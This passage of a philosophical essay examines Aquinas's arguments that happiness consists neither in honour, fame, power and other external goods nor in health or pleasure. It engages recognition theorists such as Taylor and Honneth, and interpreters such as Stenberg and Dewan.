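Boethius wrote that people who receive false praise must blush to hear it. But Hale might feel no shame, and he might even enjoy his medal more than Marsh enjoys hers. Psychologists can study whether fame and status leave people more satisfied. Aquinas's argument can succeed even if Hale is not ashamed, but only if happiness is more than a feeling. Someone who thinks happiness is a pleasant state of mind will say that Hale is better off if he enjoys the medal.

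Marsh's fame may still be useful to her. Boethius asks what a wise man could gain even from deserved praise, since he judges his own good by his conscience and not by popular talk. Marsh could answer that praise got her a laboratory. Aquinas need not object, since her fame would then be valuable as a means to something else.

### When recognition comes first

Taylor is one of several recent philosophers who argue that people depend much more deeply on how others see them. He thinks our identity, meaning our understanding of who we are, is partly shaped by whether other people recognise us. When a society treats a group as inferior, its members may come to believe that they are. Taylor cites the feminist argument that women in patriarchal societies learned to think little of themselves, so some could not take up new opportunities even after the external obstacles were gone. He calls due recognition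 "a vital human need".

According to Taylor, this need continues after childhood. We learn the language in which we describe ourselves from people close to us, and we go on defining ourselves in conversation with them, if only in our heads, after they have left our lives. He also suggests why earlier writers said so little about this need. When rank largely settled who a person was, people took recognition for granted. It became a problem when they had to find an identity of their own, because others might then refuse to recognise it.

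The German philosopher Axel Honneth (1995), in *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, distinguishes three forms of recognition: love, rights and solidarity. Heikki Ikäheimo (2022), in *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, explains how each supports a different attitude to oneself. Love gives people trust in themselves, equal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for what they contribute gives them self-esteem. People need enough of all three to flourish. In arguing for the importance of love, Honneth draws partly on the psychoanalyst René Spitz, who observed that infants deprived of maternal care became severely disturbed even when all their physical needs were met.

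If these philosophers are right, recognition can help to produce the good as well as follow from it. Parents love a baby before it has achieved anything, and their love helps it become able to achieve things. Suppose Marsh, as a girl, thought science was for boys until a teacher took her questions seriously. The teacher's recognition would then have helped to make her an excellent doctor.

Part of the answer is that Aquinas means something narrower by honour. Nobody has to excel to deserve a parent's love or equal rights, so these are not honours in his sense. Esteem for achievements is closer to what he means, but we learn least about it from observing infants. Philosophers disagree about how much of this esteem people need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas for the view that esteem from our family, our friends or the members of some group we belong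 to is enough. Others reply that we need the esteem of society at large to appear in public without shame, but even that is far from needing to be famous.

Recognition can also follow one good and precede another. Arto Laitinen (2002), in *Interpersonal recognition*, argues that recognition is both a response to value and a precondition of being a person. Laitinen's later article, *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, adds that the demand for recognition rests on capacities the individual already has. Marsh's teacher noticed the girl's real ability, so the ability caused the teacher's knowledge, as article 3 requires. The teacher's encouragement then helped the girl develop that ability.

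Not everyone would accept this account. In *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition*, Ikäheimo counts Honneth and Laitinen among those who think recognition responds to existing values, and contrasts this with the view that recognition creates our basic norms and institutions. Aquinas could not accept the second view, at least about the human good, because he thinks human nature determines what is good for us before anyone recognises it.

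### A condition and the complete good

Aquinas's best reply is that something can be necessary for a good life without being the complete good. Breathing, for example, is necessary for becoming a doctor, but a doctor's happiness does not consist in breathing. Recognition may likewise be necessary for living well, but someone whom everybody loves and respects can still be seriously ill, or ignorant, or have nothing worthwhile to do. Honneth need not disagree. As Ikäheimo describes his theory, recognition gives people the psychological resources they need to realise themselves, which leaves open what they do with those resources.

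The reply prevents Aquinas from saying that other people's good opinion contributes nothing to happiness. This should not be much of a problem for his account of the imperfect happiness of this life, which already requires property and health, since he could add recognition to those requirements.

This reply does not answer Laitinen (2023), who argues in *Mutual Recognition and Well-Being* that being loved, respected and esteemed by others makes our lives better in itself, apart from any effect on how we feel or what we achieve. He thinks human beings are by nature partly made up of their relations to others, and that good relations fulfil that nature. He agrees with Aquinas that illusions are not good enough, since it is better to have people's love than merely to think one has it. But he believes that what we receive from others can be part of our own good even though we do not produce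 it.

To answer Laitinen, Aquinas has to say that a part of the good is not the whole of it. Laitinen would accept this, because in his theory recognition is only one part of well-being, along with the quality of our experiences and success in worthwhile aims. They may still disagree about whether other people's regard can be any part of a person's happiness. Article 2 allows that it can, if we take the word "principally" seriously, but article 3 does not allow this for fame.

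## The argument against power, and four reasons against all external goods

Power is the last external good Aquinas considers. He is thinking mainly of command over other people, such as a king or governor has, although his first argument applies to any ability to get things done. In article 4 he gives two reasons why happiness cannot consist in power, then four more that also apply to wealth, honour and fame.

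### A source of action

Aquinas first argues that power is a principle, or source of action, whereas happiness is the last end. A mayor can have the power to build a bridge without building one. If she never used her powers, it would be hard to say what good they did her.

This argument is too quick, because the same thing can be both a source and a goal. A woman who takes Italian lessons wants the ability to speak Italian, and once she has it, it is the source of her speaking. Aquinas also cannot say that a source is never the last end, since he thinks God is both the source and the last end of everything. He needs the narrower claim that a human ability is always an ability to do something and is worth having because of what it lets a person do. The woman wants the ability to speak Italian in order to talk to her neighbours, so it is one of her goals but not her last end.

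Aquinas had made a similar point in chapter 31 of the earlier *Summa*. In the online text, *Contra Gentiles*, he says that all power is relative to something else and the highest good is not. An abridged translation, *Of God and His Creatures*, has "over another" instead, which makes this a remark about ruling, since a king needs subjects. The broader translation gives the better argument because it also covers abilities that don't involve commanding anyone.

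A saver who simply wants to be free to leave her job is a harder case for Aquinas, because she seems to value the freedom itself. But the value of a choice depends partly on the options. A prisoner who may pick any of forty identical cells gains almost nothing from the choice. Freedom of choice may therefore be good in itself without being the complete good. This reply assumes that there is a complete good, which Thomas Hobbes denied when he described human life as a restless desire for one power after another.

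### Good and bad uses

Aquinas's second argument is that people can use power for good or for evil, while happiness is wholly good. He says that any happiness to be had from power lies in using it well, which takes virtue. *Contra Gentiles* gives a fuller version of the argument. Powers that depend on reason can produce opposite effects. For example, a doctor's knowledge of drugs enables him to cure a patient or poison him. We do not call people good or bad merely because they are able to do good or evil. But a person who had attained the highest good would be good, so the highest good cannot be power.

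This argument is stronger than the first, and Aquinas uses it to answer two of the objections in article 4. One objector says that ruling others is the highest human perfection. Aquinas replies that ruling many people well is very good, but ruling them badly is very bad. Another objector says that rulers are the people most like God, and that Scripture calls them gods. Aquinas replies that God's power is the same as God's goodness, so God can only use it well. A human ruler can become more powerful without becoming any better, and then he resembles God in power but not in goodness.

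The remaining objection is that people avoid servitude more than anything else, so they should most want its opposite, power. The inference is weak, because the opposite of a terrible thing need not be the best thing. Most people dread going blind, but being able to see does not make them happy. Aquinas replies that people naturally avoid servitude because it hinders the good use of power. He must mean power in a broad sense here, since a slave usually has no subjects to govern but does lose control over his own actions.

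A ruler can lack that control too. In a poem from the fourth book of the *Consolation* (online as *Tyranny of Wickedness*), Boethius imagines stripping proud kings of their robes and finding them in chains. Greed, anger, sorrow and hope rule such a king, so he does not do what he himself wants.

### The frightened ruler

In the "On the contrary" passage, Aquinas argues that power is too imperfect to be the perfect good, and quotes Boethius on a ruler who goes about with guards and lives in fear. The older English translation of article 4 suggests that he fears the guards themselves. In Standard Ebooks' version of the *Consolation*, he terrifies people but fears them more than they fear him, and the Latin that Aquinas quotes can be read the same way. However, Boethius adds that such a man is at the mercy of his own servants.

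Boethius also mentions a tyrant who compared the fears of a throne to a sword hanging over a man's head. The notes in *Facta & Verba* identify the tyrant as Dionysius of Syracuse and the sword as that of Damocles. A king's friends are no safer. Nero forced his old tutor Seneca to choose how to die, and another emperor left Papinian, who had long been powerful at court, to be killed by soldiers. Boethius says both men had been willing to give up their power but could not do so in time.

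He also has a more ambitious argument. If power makes a king happy, then lack of power must make him wretched. However large his kingdom, more peoples live outside it than in it, so on balance he must be wretched. This proves too much, because a king of Cyprus need not be troubled by his lack of power over China unless he wants to rule China.

The stories show that power is often dangerous, and *Contra Gentiles* offers a reason for this. Human power depends on what other people want and believe, and they change their minds. The greater the power, the more people it depends on, and so the more ways it can be destroyed. An emperor needs his generals, tax collectors and guards, and any of these groups may be able to bring him down. But having many subjects can also protect a ruler. A shopkeeper with one assistant has nobody to command if the assistant leaves, while a king with a million subjects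 will hardly notice the loss of one. Aquinas's point holds best when a ruler depends on a few groups and cannot do without any of them.

### What a king gets for ruling

Aquinas also wrote *De Regno*, a short treatise on government for a king of Cyprus, translated as *On Kingship* (1949). *De Regimine Principum and Its Historical Background* argues that the king was almost certainly Hugh II, who died in his teens in 1267, and that Aquinas then left the work unfinished. In the first book, Aquinas asks what reward a good king should expect. Ruling for the benefit of others is hard work, and it might seem too great a burden without a reward. Aquinas hardly considers power itself as the reward, because ruling is the work for which the king deserves one.

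Cicero had said that glory should sustain a ruler, and Aristotle that rulers who are not content with honour and glory turn into tyrants. Aquinas objects that a king who wants everyone's favour has to please everyone, and so becomes a slave to each person. Such a king may start wars to make his name, or learn to imitate virtues he does not have. Aquinas concedes that it is better for a king to want glory than money or pleasure, since he will at least be afraid of what good people think. But Aquinas holds that God is the only adequate reward for a king.

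Aquinas then promises good kings an especially high degree of happiness in heaven. He argues that it takes more virtue to govern a kingdom than a household, and that a good king helps more people than a private person can. A king also has more opportunities to do wrong, and many people who seemed virtuous in a humble position become corrupt when they reach a high one. So a king who stays good deserves more credit, while a tyrant faces a worse punishment than an ordinary thief or murderer. This fits article 4 well, since power can make a life go much better or much worse depending on how the ruler uses it.

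He also tells the king that justice usually benefits a ruler in this life. A tyrant has few real friends, and he has to spend more on soldiers to protect him than he can steal from his subjects. Fear keeps them obedient only until they see a chance to rebel. A good king is safer, because his subjects love him and will take risks to defend him. If Aquinas is right about this, Boethius's example of the frightened ruler is a better argument against tyranny than against power.

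### Four reasons against all external goods

In the second half of article 4, Aquinas gives four reasons why happiness cannot consist in any external good.

1. Happiness is the highest good, so it is incompatible with any evil. But bad people have external goods as well as good people.
2. Happiness is sufficient by itself, so a happy person lacks no good that she needs. But a person can have any one of the external goods and still lack wisdom, health or something else that she needs.
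3. Happiness is the perfect good, so no evil can come to anyone from it. But external goods sometimes harm the people who have them.
4. Human beings are naturally directed to happiness, so they must be directed to it by principles within themselves. But external goods come from outside causes, and mostly from fortune.

Aquinas had already argued in *Contra Gentiles* that riches depend on fortune and may come to evil men, and he repeated both points in the chapter on power. In the same chapters he also objected that riches and power are unstable. Instability is not one of the four reasons in the later work, although he still mentions it when he discusses fame.

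For the third reason, Aquinas quotes Ecclesiastes on riches that a man keeps to his own hurt, and says that the same is true of the other three goods, but gives no examples for them. Boethius had described the drawbacks of each good in *The Consolation of Philosophy*. To pile up money you must take it from whoever has it now, and to get high office you must beg from those who can give it. Power exposes you to your subjects' plots, and the pursuit of glory destroys your peace of mind. The table gives an example for each reason and each good.

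| | Wealth | Honour | Fame | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad people have it | A slave trader makes a fortune | Dr Hale accepts a medal for a cure he knows is useless | Popular songs praise a murderous pirate | Nero rules Rome |
| Its owner can lack other goods | A banker has an incurable disease | A general with many medals has no friends | A well-known singer cannot read | A king has no idea how to govern |
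| It can harm its owner | Robbers kill a merchant for his gold | A soldier dies trying to live up to his last medal | A stranger stalks a film star | Soldiers kill Papinian |
| It often comes by luck | A man inherits a house from an uncle he never met | A general happens to see one of two equally brave soldiers | A film makes an old song famous | Hugh II inherits Cyprus as a child |

Each of the first three reasons needs only one example for each external good, and examples are easy to find. If wealth were happiness, every rich person would be happy, so a single rich person who was not would refute the claim. Aquinas therefore does not need to claim that the rich are usually wicked or that fame usually does harm. His argument is also compatible with what he tells the king of Cyprus, that just rulers tend to do better than tyrants. The premises about happiness are more open to dispute than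 the examples.

### Bad people and missing goods

Someone could accept that a slave trader is wicked but deny that his wickedness makes him less happy, since his cruelty is bad for his victims while he sleeps soundly and eats well. Aquinas's argument requires that vice be bad for the person who has it. He accepts this because he thinks happiness is the complete good of a human being and virtue is part of what makes a human being good. But anyone who thinks happiness is getting what one wants will want an independent argument for this, and the first general reason does not supply one.

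If we grant the premise, it rules out many things besides money, including health, since bad people can be healthy. Friendship is a harder case, because it passes this test only if bad people, such as a gang of thieves, cannot be true friends. In *On Kingship* Aquinas says that friendship unites good people, and that a tyrant and his subjects can have little of it because they have so little in common.

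Most knowledge also fails this test, since a poisoner may be an excellent chemist. Aquinas would accept this. In the chapter of the earlier *Summa* that INTERS reproduces, he excludes the sciences of lower things from the highest happiness because happiness must be concerned with the noblest objects. But even theology fails the test, since a theologian can be wicked. The knowledge that passes is the direct vision of God, which Aquinas thinks no wicked person can have.

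The argument from missing goods requires fewer assumptions, because it relies only on the requirement that happiness be complete. Wealth fails this requirement, but so does everything else on an ordinary list of good things. A healthy woman may be lonely, a woman with loyal friends may be ill, and a learned woman may be both. The argument works equally well against any single score proposed as a measure of how well a person is doing.

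Because this argument rules out so many things, it shows little about what is wrong with wealth or power in particular. It also rules out the goods only one at a time, so it leaves open whether all of them together might be enough for happiness, a question Aquinas does not settle until article 8.

These two reasons are closely related, because Aquinas thinks an evil is the absence of a good that ought to be there, as blindness is the absence of sight in an animal that should be able to see. Saying that a happy person suffers no evil is therefore much the same as saying that she lacks no good she ought to have. But the first reason draws attention to virtue, and people are less likely to feel the lack of virtue than the lack of money or health.

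### Harm

The argument from harm depends on what we count as harm from a good. When robbers kill a merchant for his gold, the robbers do the harm, and the gold only gives them a motive. If we count only the harm that a good does by itself, the gold is harmless, and perhaps most wealth is too.

If we also count harm that comes from what other people do because of a good, hardly any good is harmless. The army may conscript a healthy man and leave his sick brother at home. A woman may lose her savings by guaranteeing a friend's loan, and criminals may kill a witness because of what she knows. Even virtue can lead to harm, since courage gets people killed, and Aquinas's church honoured martyrs who died for their faith. He could hardly conclude that their faith was no part of their good.

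Boethius's list helps the argument a little, because the drawbacks on it are more closely tied to the goods themselves. A man who wants everyone's admiration has to worry about losing it, even if nobody attacks him. But not everyone suffers such drawbacks, since an heiress need not take her money from anybody and some rulers die peacefully.

The argument is sound if happiness means perfect happiness. Aquinas thinks that nobody in heaven can lose the vision of God or suffer because of it. By that standard, wealth is disqualified if even one person loses it or suffers because of it. It would be unreasonable to hold any good in this life to the same standard, including the ones Aquinas values most.

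### Fortune and what people do for themselves

The fourth reason is about where happiness comes from. In the prologue to the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that man is the principle of his own actions because he has free will and control over what he does. In *Contra Gentiles*, he connects this with fortune. Things that depend on fortune happen independently of rational effort, but a human being must reach his proper end through reason.

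Aquinas says only that external goods come from fortune in most cases, but people often earn their money, and sometimes their fame. A carpenter who makes good tables does not owe his income to luck in the way that an heir does, though even he depends on customers who want tables. Aquinas's claim is about how the world happens to work.

A better version of the argument is that a person can receive external goods from others without doing anything. While a woman sleeps, someone can put a million euros into her bank account and a committee can award her a prize, but nobody can understand a theorem or love her children for her. If happiness is an activity, as Aquinas argues in question 3, it has to be something she does. This version counts against wealth, honour, fame and inherited power, whether or not they come by luck.

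This argument doesn't apply equally to all other goods. It doesn't count against understanding, although a person may need luck to find a good teacher. It counts in part against friendship, since a person can love her friends but cannot produce their love for her. Health is difficult to place, because it is neither an external good like money nor something a person does. A woman can look after her health, but she may also have been born with a weak heart. Aquinas gives separate arguments in the next article that health cannot constitute happiness.

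The greatest difficulty for this argument is Aquinas's own view, which Stenberg points out, that no human being can reach perfect happiness unless God intervenes. If an outside cause disqualifies wealth, it might seem to disqualify the vision of God too. Aquinas can answer that God's help is not a matter of fortune, and that it completes a desire and a capacity that people already have by nature. A person who sees God also does the seeing herself, though she needs help. This answer seems right, but it means that coming from outside is not enough to disqualify a good. External goods are disqualified because a person can receive them without any activity of her own that amounts to happiness.

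### If happiness comes in degrees

The first three reasons hold wealth and power to a standard that allows no exceptions. Many people think happiness comes in degrees, and on that view the reasons prove less. The slave trader's wealth might make him somewhat happy even though he is wicked. The harm that wealth does would have to be weighed against its benefits. The argument from missing goods would still show that nobody can tell how happy a man is from his bank balance alone, since he might be ill or friendless, but it would not show that the money adds nothing to his happiness.

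Aquinas himself thinks happiness comes in degrees. Some people in heaven are happier than others because they see God more clearly, and people on earth also differ in how happy they are. On Stenberg's reading of Aquinas, these differences depend on how good a person's activity is, how much she enjoys it, and how long she keeps it up. Since imperfect happiness is never complete, the fact that a rich man lacks something does not show that wealth is no part of his happiness.

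The better version of the argument from fortune survives this change best because it does not depend on completeness. If a woman who loves teaching children to read inherits €100,000, then on Stenberg's account she is no happier, in Aquinas's sense, on the day the money arrives. She will be happier if it lets her teach better, enjoy teaching more because she has stopped worrying about the rent, or go on teaching for a few more years.

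## The argument against health and pleasure

Aquinas next considers goods that are closer to the person who has them, first the goods of the body, chiefly health (article 5), and then pleasure (article 6). Pleasure is the most serious rival to his own answer, because people plainly want it for its own sake.

### Health and the captain's ship

In article 5 Aquinas compares a person to a ship. A captain takes care of his ship, but preserving it is not his ultimate goal, because a ship is for sailing. In the same way, Aquinas says, each human being is entrusted to his own will and reason. Human beings are not the highest good, so they too exist for something beyond themselves. Their last end therefore cannot be their own survival or the health that supports it.

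This argument depends on the claim that human beings exist for a further end, though not on any particular view of the soul. A ship has a purpose because people built it for one, but someone can agree that human beings are not the highest good and still deny that they exist for the sake of anything. Even if human beings have no further end, they seem to value survival largely for what they can do while they are alive, since few would want to live to a hundred in a coma.

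Aquinas then argues that even if survival were the last end, it would not be a good of the body. A human being consists of soul and body, and he thinks the body depends on the soul for its existence while the soul can exist without the body. He also thinks the body exists for the soul, as tools exist for the worker who uses them, so the body's goods serve the soul's goods.

Both of these claims depend on Aquinas's view of the soul. *The Human Body and Human Happiness in Aquinas's Summa Theologiae* (Trabbic, 2011) explains that, for Aquinas, the intellect needs the senses to supply its material, but no bodily organ does the understanding. He infers that the soul can exist on its own, though it is only part of a human being. Anyone who thinks the brain does the understanding will reject this inference, but may still agree that people want healthy legs to walk and healthy eyes to see. If people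 also want health because feeling well is pleasant, that is a reason to consider pleasure.

Trabbic also asks whether the happiness of the saints is still human happiness, since Aquinas insists that a human being is body and soul together. Aquinas thinks the souls of the saints see God before their bodies rise from the dead, so the body contributes nothing to their happiness at that stage, and Trabbic finds that it contributes little even afterwards. The imperfect happiness of this life does not raise this problem, because people cannot think without images from the senses and illness can hinder any virtuous activity. On Trabbic's reading, Aquinas requires only enough health for a person to use her mind well.

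### Where delight comes from

Aquinas points out in article 6 that people use the word "pleasure" mainly for bodily pleasures, because these are the best known. He thinks other delights, such as the delight of understanding something, are better, but his main argument applies to both kinds.

1. A person feels delight because she has some good that suits her.
2. If that good is the perfect good, then in having it she has happiness itself.
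3. If it is an imperfect good, then in having it she has a share in happiness, or at least seems to.
4. So delight results from happiness, or from a real or apparent share in it.
5. What results from happiness is not what happiness is.
6. So happiness does not consist in delight.

Aquinas counts a person as having a good if they have it in reality, in hope or in memory. A woman can enjoy a week by the sea while she is there, in the months before, when she looks forward to it, and for years afterwards, when she remembers it. Later in the *Summa Theologiae*, in question 32, Aquinas says that delight is greatest when the good is present. He ranks hope above memory because someone who hopes for a thing has some power to get it.

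Counting hope as a way of having a good stretches the idea of having rather far. In April the woman has only a booking and some pleasant thoughts. If the hotel burns down in July, she will have been delighted for months about a holiday that never took place. Aquinas could say that she enjoyed the prospect, which was real enough in April. But then a person can delight in a good that she will never get.

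The good a person delights in may also be merely apparent. A man who misreads his lottery ticket may be just as delighted as a real winner, even though he has won nothing. His delight shows only that he believes he has something good. The same is true of people's reports that they are satisfied with their lives or with an AI system's answer.

### The capacity to laugh

Aquinas calls the delight that follows happiness a proper accident of it. He explains this with an example standard in medieval logic. A human being is by definition a mortal animal with reason. The capacity to laugh is not part of that definition but follows from it, since it takes reason to see that something is funny and a body to laugh at it. All human beings have this capacity, and on Aquinas's view no other creature does.

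In geometry, for example, the angles of any flat triangle add up to 180 degrees, and no other flat figure with straight sides has that total. But a triangle is defined as a figure with three sides, and the total follows from this. Two features can therefore always occur together even though one explains the other. Likewise, even if all happy people, and only happy people, felt a certain kind of delight, it would not follow that happiness is delight.

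The example illustrates Aquinas's conclusion without proving it. It shows that delight could always accompany happiness without being happiness, but he still needs the first premise to show that delight depends on a good the person has. The comparison also does not fit every delight. Nobody has the human capacity to laugh without being human, but the man with the lottery ticket is delighted without being happy. So only delight in the perfect good is strictly a proper accident of happiness, while lesser delights follow from lesser goods or from mistakes.

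### Wanting delight for its own sake

The first objection in article 6 rests on Aristotle's remark that it is absurd to ask someone why he wants to be delighted. Delight therefore seems to fit the definition of the last end better than anything else.

Aquinas replies that delight is desire coming to rest in a good. He compares this with a falling stone, which, in the physics of his time, moved downwards and stayed at the bottom because of the same natural tendency. Similarly, a person who wants a good thereby wants to rest in it, so wanting the good and wanting the delight are a single desire.

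He then distinguishes two senses of wanting delight "for" something. If "for" refers to a further goal, people want delight for its own sake. A father who goes to hear his daughter sing does not want the pleasure in order to get something else. But if "for" refers to what makes the delight desirable, he wants it because of her singing. The singing gives his delight its character, so he would feel a different delight watching her play football. Aquinas therefore accepts Aristotle's remark but denies that it makes delight the highest good.

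Two other objections are that pleasure attracts people strongly and that every creature wants it. Aquinas replies to the first that bodily pleasures are strong because human knowledge begins with the senses, so people notice what the senses do more than what the intellect does. He replies to the second that everyone wants delight just as everyone wants good, but they want delight because of the good and not the other way round.

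This last claim is not obviously true. People often eat a second slice of cake because it tastes nice, without thinking about any other good. Aquinas accepts something like this for animals. In question 4 he says that desires based on the senses aim at what is delightful, so animals eat for pleasure. On his account, eating is pleasant so that animals will not neglect to feed themselves, and in that sense the pleasure exists for the sake of the eating. He thinks people can instead seek food for its good, because the intellect can recognise it as good and not only as pleasant. But people who can seek food for this reason do not always do so.

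### Why bodily pleasure does worse

Aquinas argues separately that bodily pleasure is not even a proper accident of happiness. Bodily pleasure comes from a good perceived by the senses, which work through bodily organs and perceive only particular things, such as the taste of this honey. The intellect can understand what honey is in general, and that understanding applies to an unlimited number of instances. Aquinas concludes that the intellect works without a bodily organ and is in a way infinite compared with the body. A good that suits the body is therefore tiny compared with the good of the soul, and it cannot be the perfect good from which the greatest delight follows.

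The argument depends on the intellect's being immaterial, but many philosophers now think that brains can form general ideas. Even if Aquinas is right about the intellect, its ability to think about unlimited things doesn't show that the goods it grasps are enormously better than the pleasure of a meal. The argument from missing goods, which he used against wealth and power, would have been simpler, since a person might have every bodily pleasure and still lack wisdom or friends.

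In chapter 27 of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas gives another argument, without mentioning the immaterial intellect. If something has a feature by its own nature, more of it has more of the feature. For example, if hot things warm us, hotter things warm us more. So if bodily pleasures were good in themselves, it would be best to enjoy them as much as possible. But enjoying them too much is a vice, harms the body, and hinders further pleasures of the same kind.

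A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, has an easy answer to the last two points. Suppose two glasses of wine give a man 10 units of pleasure. A whole bottle gives him 14 this evening, but tomorrow's headache takes away 12. The bottle leaves him with 2 units, so he gets more pleasure by drinking less. On this view, excess is bad because it reduces a person's total pleasure. Aquinas directs the chapter partly against the Epicureans, but Epicurus also advised people to pass up pleasures that bring greater trouble later.

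A hedonist has more trouble explaining why excess is a vice if he agrees that it would be one even if it caused no headache. Aquinas adds that people praise temperance, which would be odd if bodily pleasure were the human good, since temperate people hold back from it. A hedonist can reply that temperance is useful because it protects future pleasure, so the two sides disagree about why it is admirable.

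Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out every kind of delight. Aquinas could hardly say that anyone might take too much delight in God, so he needs the main argument of article 6 to rule out that kind.

### Delight in the vision of God

Aquinas denies that happiness is delight, but he thinks no one could be perfectly happy without it. In article 1 of question 4 he says that happiness requires delight in the way that fire requires heat. Heat comes with the fire, rather than being needed beforehand, as lessons are needed before a student can know a subject. In the same way, a person who attains the highest good necessarily delights in it, because her desire has come to rest.

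One objection in the next article, *Whether in happiness vision ranks before delight?*, is that delight perfects an activity, as Aristotle says, and what perfects a thing ranks above it. Another is that people do things for the delight they bring, so the delight must be more desirable than the activity. Aquinas replies that the will rests in an activity only because the activity is good. Seeing God is therefore the greater good, and the delight is good because the vision is.

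Aquinas had already argued in question 3 that no act of the will could be the attainment of happiness. Vial (2025), in *Integrating the Various Human Dimensions into the Vision of God in Heaven*, draws attention to Aquinas's example of a man who covets money. If the man could get the money by an act of will, he would have it as soon as he wanted it. In fact he has to get it in some other way, and he wants it before he has it and delights in it afterwards, so neither act of will is the attainment. Aquinas thinks a person attains God by understanding, so the attainment belongs to the intellect.

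In article 3 of question 34, however, Aquinas disagrees with Plato, who thought that no pleasure was the greatest good, and says that a certain delight can be called the greatest of human goods. He again distinguishes between the thing and its attainment, so the last end can mean either God or the enjoyment of God, which includes delight. In the second sense, delight belongs to the best thing a human being can have. But he adds that it has this rank because it is perfect rest in what is best, not simply because it is a delight.

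### The charge of spiritual hedonism

The philosopher Leslie Dewart thought that Aquinas had not moved far enough from hedonism. In *The Future of Belief* (1966) he complained that Christians had come to treat eternal bliss and eternal suffering as the most important facts of life, and he thought Aquinas's work supported this "spiritual hedonism". Dewart knew that Aquinas distinguished happiness from delight but thought the distinction made little difference. He argued that if delight is certain to accompany happiness, a believer could seek the delight for its own sake, which Aquinas's principles would treat as a little imperfect but not basically wrong.

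Dewan (1971), in *Leslie Dewart and "Spiritual Hedonism"*, replies that seeking delight in God for its own sake would not even be imperfect. God and delight in God are two aspects of a single goal, so a person who seeks the delight for its own sake also seeks God for his own sake. Someone who tried to prefer the delight to God would miss it, because the delight is rest in God. Dewan suspects that Dewart was imagining a bodily pleasure. A child can want honey for its sweetness without knowing that it is nourishing, but delight in God cannot be separated from God in this way.

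Dewart also disliked the idea that people could judge how well they were living by how much delight they found in it. Dewan accepts the idea, because Aquinas says that a good person is one who enjoys acting well. Dewan thinks that a delight of the intellect comes with an understanding of its object, so nobody would mistake a bad one for a good one. Merely feeling good would be a poor guide, since some people feel good when they are cruel.

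Dewan is right that Aquinas is not a hedonist in the usual sense. A hedonist thinks other things are good because they bring pleasure, and Aquinas thinks the best pleasure is good because of its object. But Dewan is too confident about recognising good delights. A fanatic may understand well what delights him and still be wrong to think it good. Aquinas allows for this when he says that the good a person delights in may be only apparent. Delight can therefore guide a person only if her judgement is already sound, and Dewan admits that nobody can be certain of her own spiritual state.

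### Whether enjoyment is part of happiness

Scholars also disagree about whether Aquinas leaves delight outside happiness altogether. On the traditional reading, perfect happiness is the vision of God alone, and delight merely follows it. Jesuit commentators at Coimbra defended this reading around 1600, and it is still the usual one. Vial quotes Aquinas's commentary on John's gospel, which calls delight the "completion and crown" of happiness but says that the substance of happiness is the vision.

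Stenberg argues instead that perfect happiness consists in both seeing God and enjoying God, with the seeing more important. He thinks Aquinas compares delight with a proper accident only to model how delight is related to seeing God. Aquinas says that delight is "like" such an accident, and in his early commentary on the *Sentences*, a theology textbook, he had compared it with a man's health. Stenberg thinks Aquinas dropped that earlier comparison because a man can exist without being healthy, whereas nobody can see God without delight.

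Stenberg also interprets the articles in light of the debates of Aquinas's time. Aquinas's teacher Albert the Great and the Franciscan John Pecham both gave the will a larger role in happiness than the intellect. If they were his opponents, Aquinas needed to show that the vision of God ranked above delight, but he did not need to exclude delight from happiness.

Some of Stenberg's evidence is in article 6 itself. In the Latin, Aquinas says that happiness does not "principally" consist in the higher delights, though the older English translation leaves out "principally". Stenberg takes this to imply that happiness partly consists in them. But Aquinas uses the same word about honour in article 2, and few readers would conclude that he thought perfect happiness partly consisted in honour, so the word cannot settle the matter.

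Two passages from later questions give Stenberg stronger support. In question 3, Aquinas describes the essence of happiness as the attainment or enjoyment of the last end. In question 5, he says that one person can be happier than another by enjoying God more, which would be strange if enjoyment were only an effect of happiness. A defender of the traditional reading can answer that "enjoyment" in these passages mainly means attaining God, but this is somewhat strained because Aquinas's word, *fruitio*, normally includes delight. The traditional reading has plainer support in article 6 and in article 4 of question 3, where Aquinas says outright that delight is not the essence of happiness.

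The disagreement matters most for happiness in this life. In *The Heart of Happiness* (2025), Stenberg argues that every kind of happiness Aquinas recognises consists in engaging in a genuinely good activity and enjoying it. Suppose two hospital volunteers read to patients equally well and from equally good motives, but one loves it and the other is bored. On Stenberg's interpretation, only the first is happy while she reads. If delight were no part of happiness, the second might be happy too, although Aquinas would expect a virtuous person to enjoy doing good. On both interpretations, someone who is delighted without doing or having anything good is not happy.

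### The fire and the warmth

A hedonist can accept much of article 6 and still reject its conclusion. He can agree that people are always delighted about something and that their delight depends on it, but he will deny that this makes the object the valuable thing. He can turn Aquinas's comparison with fire against him. Heat depends on fire, but a man who comes in from the snow lights a fire because he wants the heat. Health can depend on medicine, and nobody infers that health is valuable because medicine is. In the same way, perhaps we call music and friendship good only because they delight us.

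Aquinas can reply that delight, unlike the warmth a man gets from a fire, depends on what the person thinks of its object. When a mother hears that her son has survived an operation, she is delighted because she thinks it is good that he is alive. If she believed that his survival had no value except for the delight it gave her, she would no longer have a reason to be delighted.

Suppose a mother could choose between two outcomes. In one, her son lives but she never finds out. In the other, he dies but she believes for the rest of her life that he is well. The second would give her more delight, yet most mothers would choose the first. The hedonist can reply that this shows only how much she loves her son, since his survival is good for him and the question is what is good for her.

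A better test concerns the person's own achievements. Suppose a mathematician believes she has proved a theorem after ten years of work, but her proof contains a mistake that nobody will ever find. She is as delighted as she would be if the proof were correct. Most people in her position would rather have the correct proof, even if it brought no extra delight, and this preference suggests that they want more than delight. Robert Nozick later raised the same issue about a whole life with his thought experiment of the experience machine. The preference is not conclusive, though, because Aquinas himself thinks people can be wrong about what is good for them, as he says the miser is, and a hedonist can say the same of anyone who prefers the correct proof.

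Aquinas therefore cannot refute the hedonist just by showing that delight depends on its object. He also needs the premise that a person is not happy if the good she delights in is an illusion. He comes close to stating it in chapter 26 of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he says that true and false happiness differ in the intellect and not in the will. A person can delight in the wrong thing just as she would in the right one, but her happiness is true only if her intellect has grasped what is truly the highest good. The premise follows if happiness is the attainment of a complete good, but a hedonist who defines happiness as a pleasant life has no reason to accept it.

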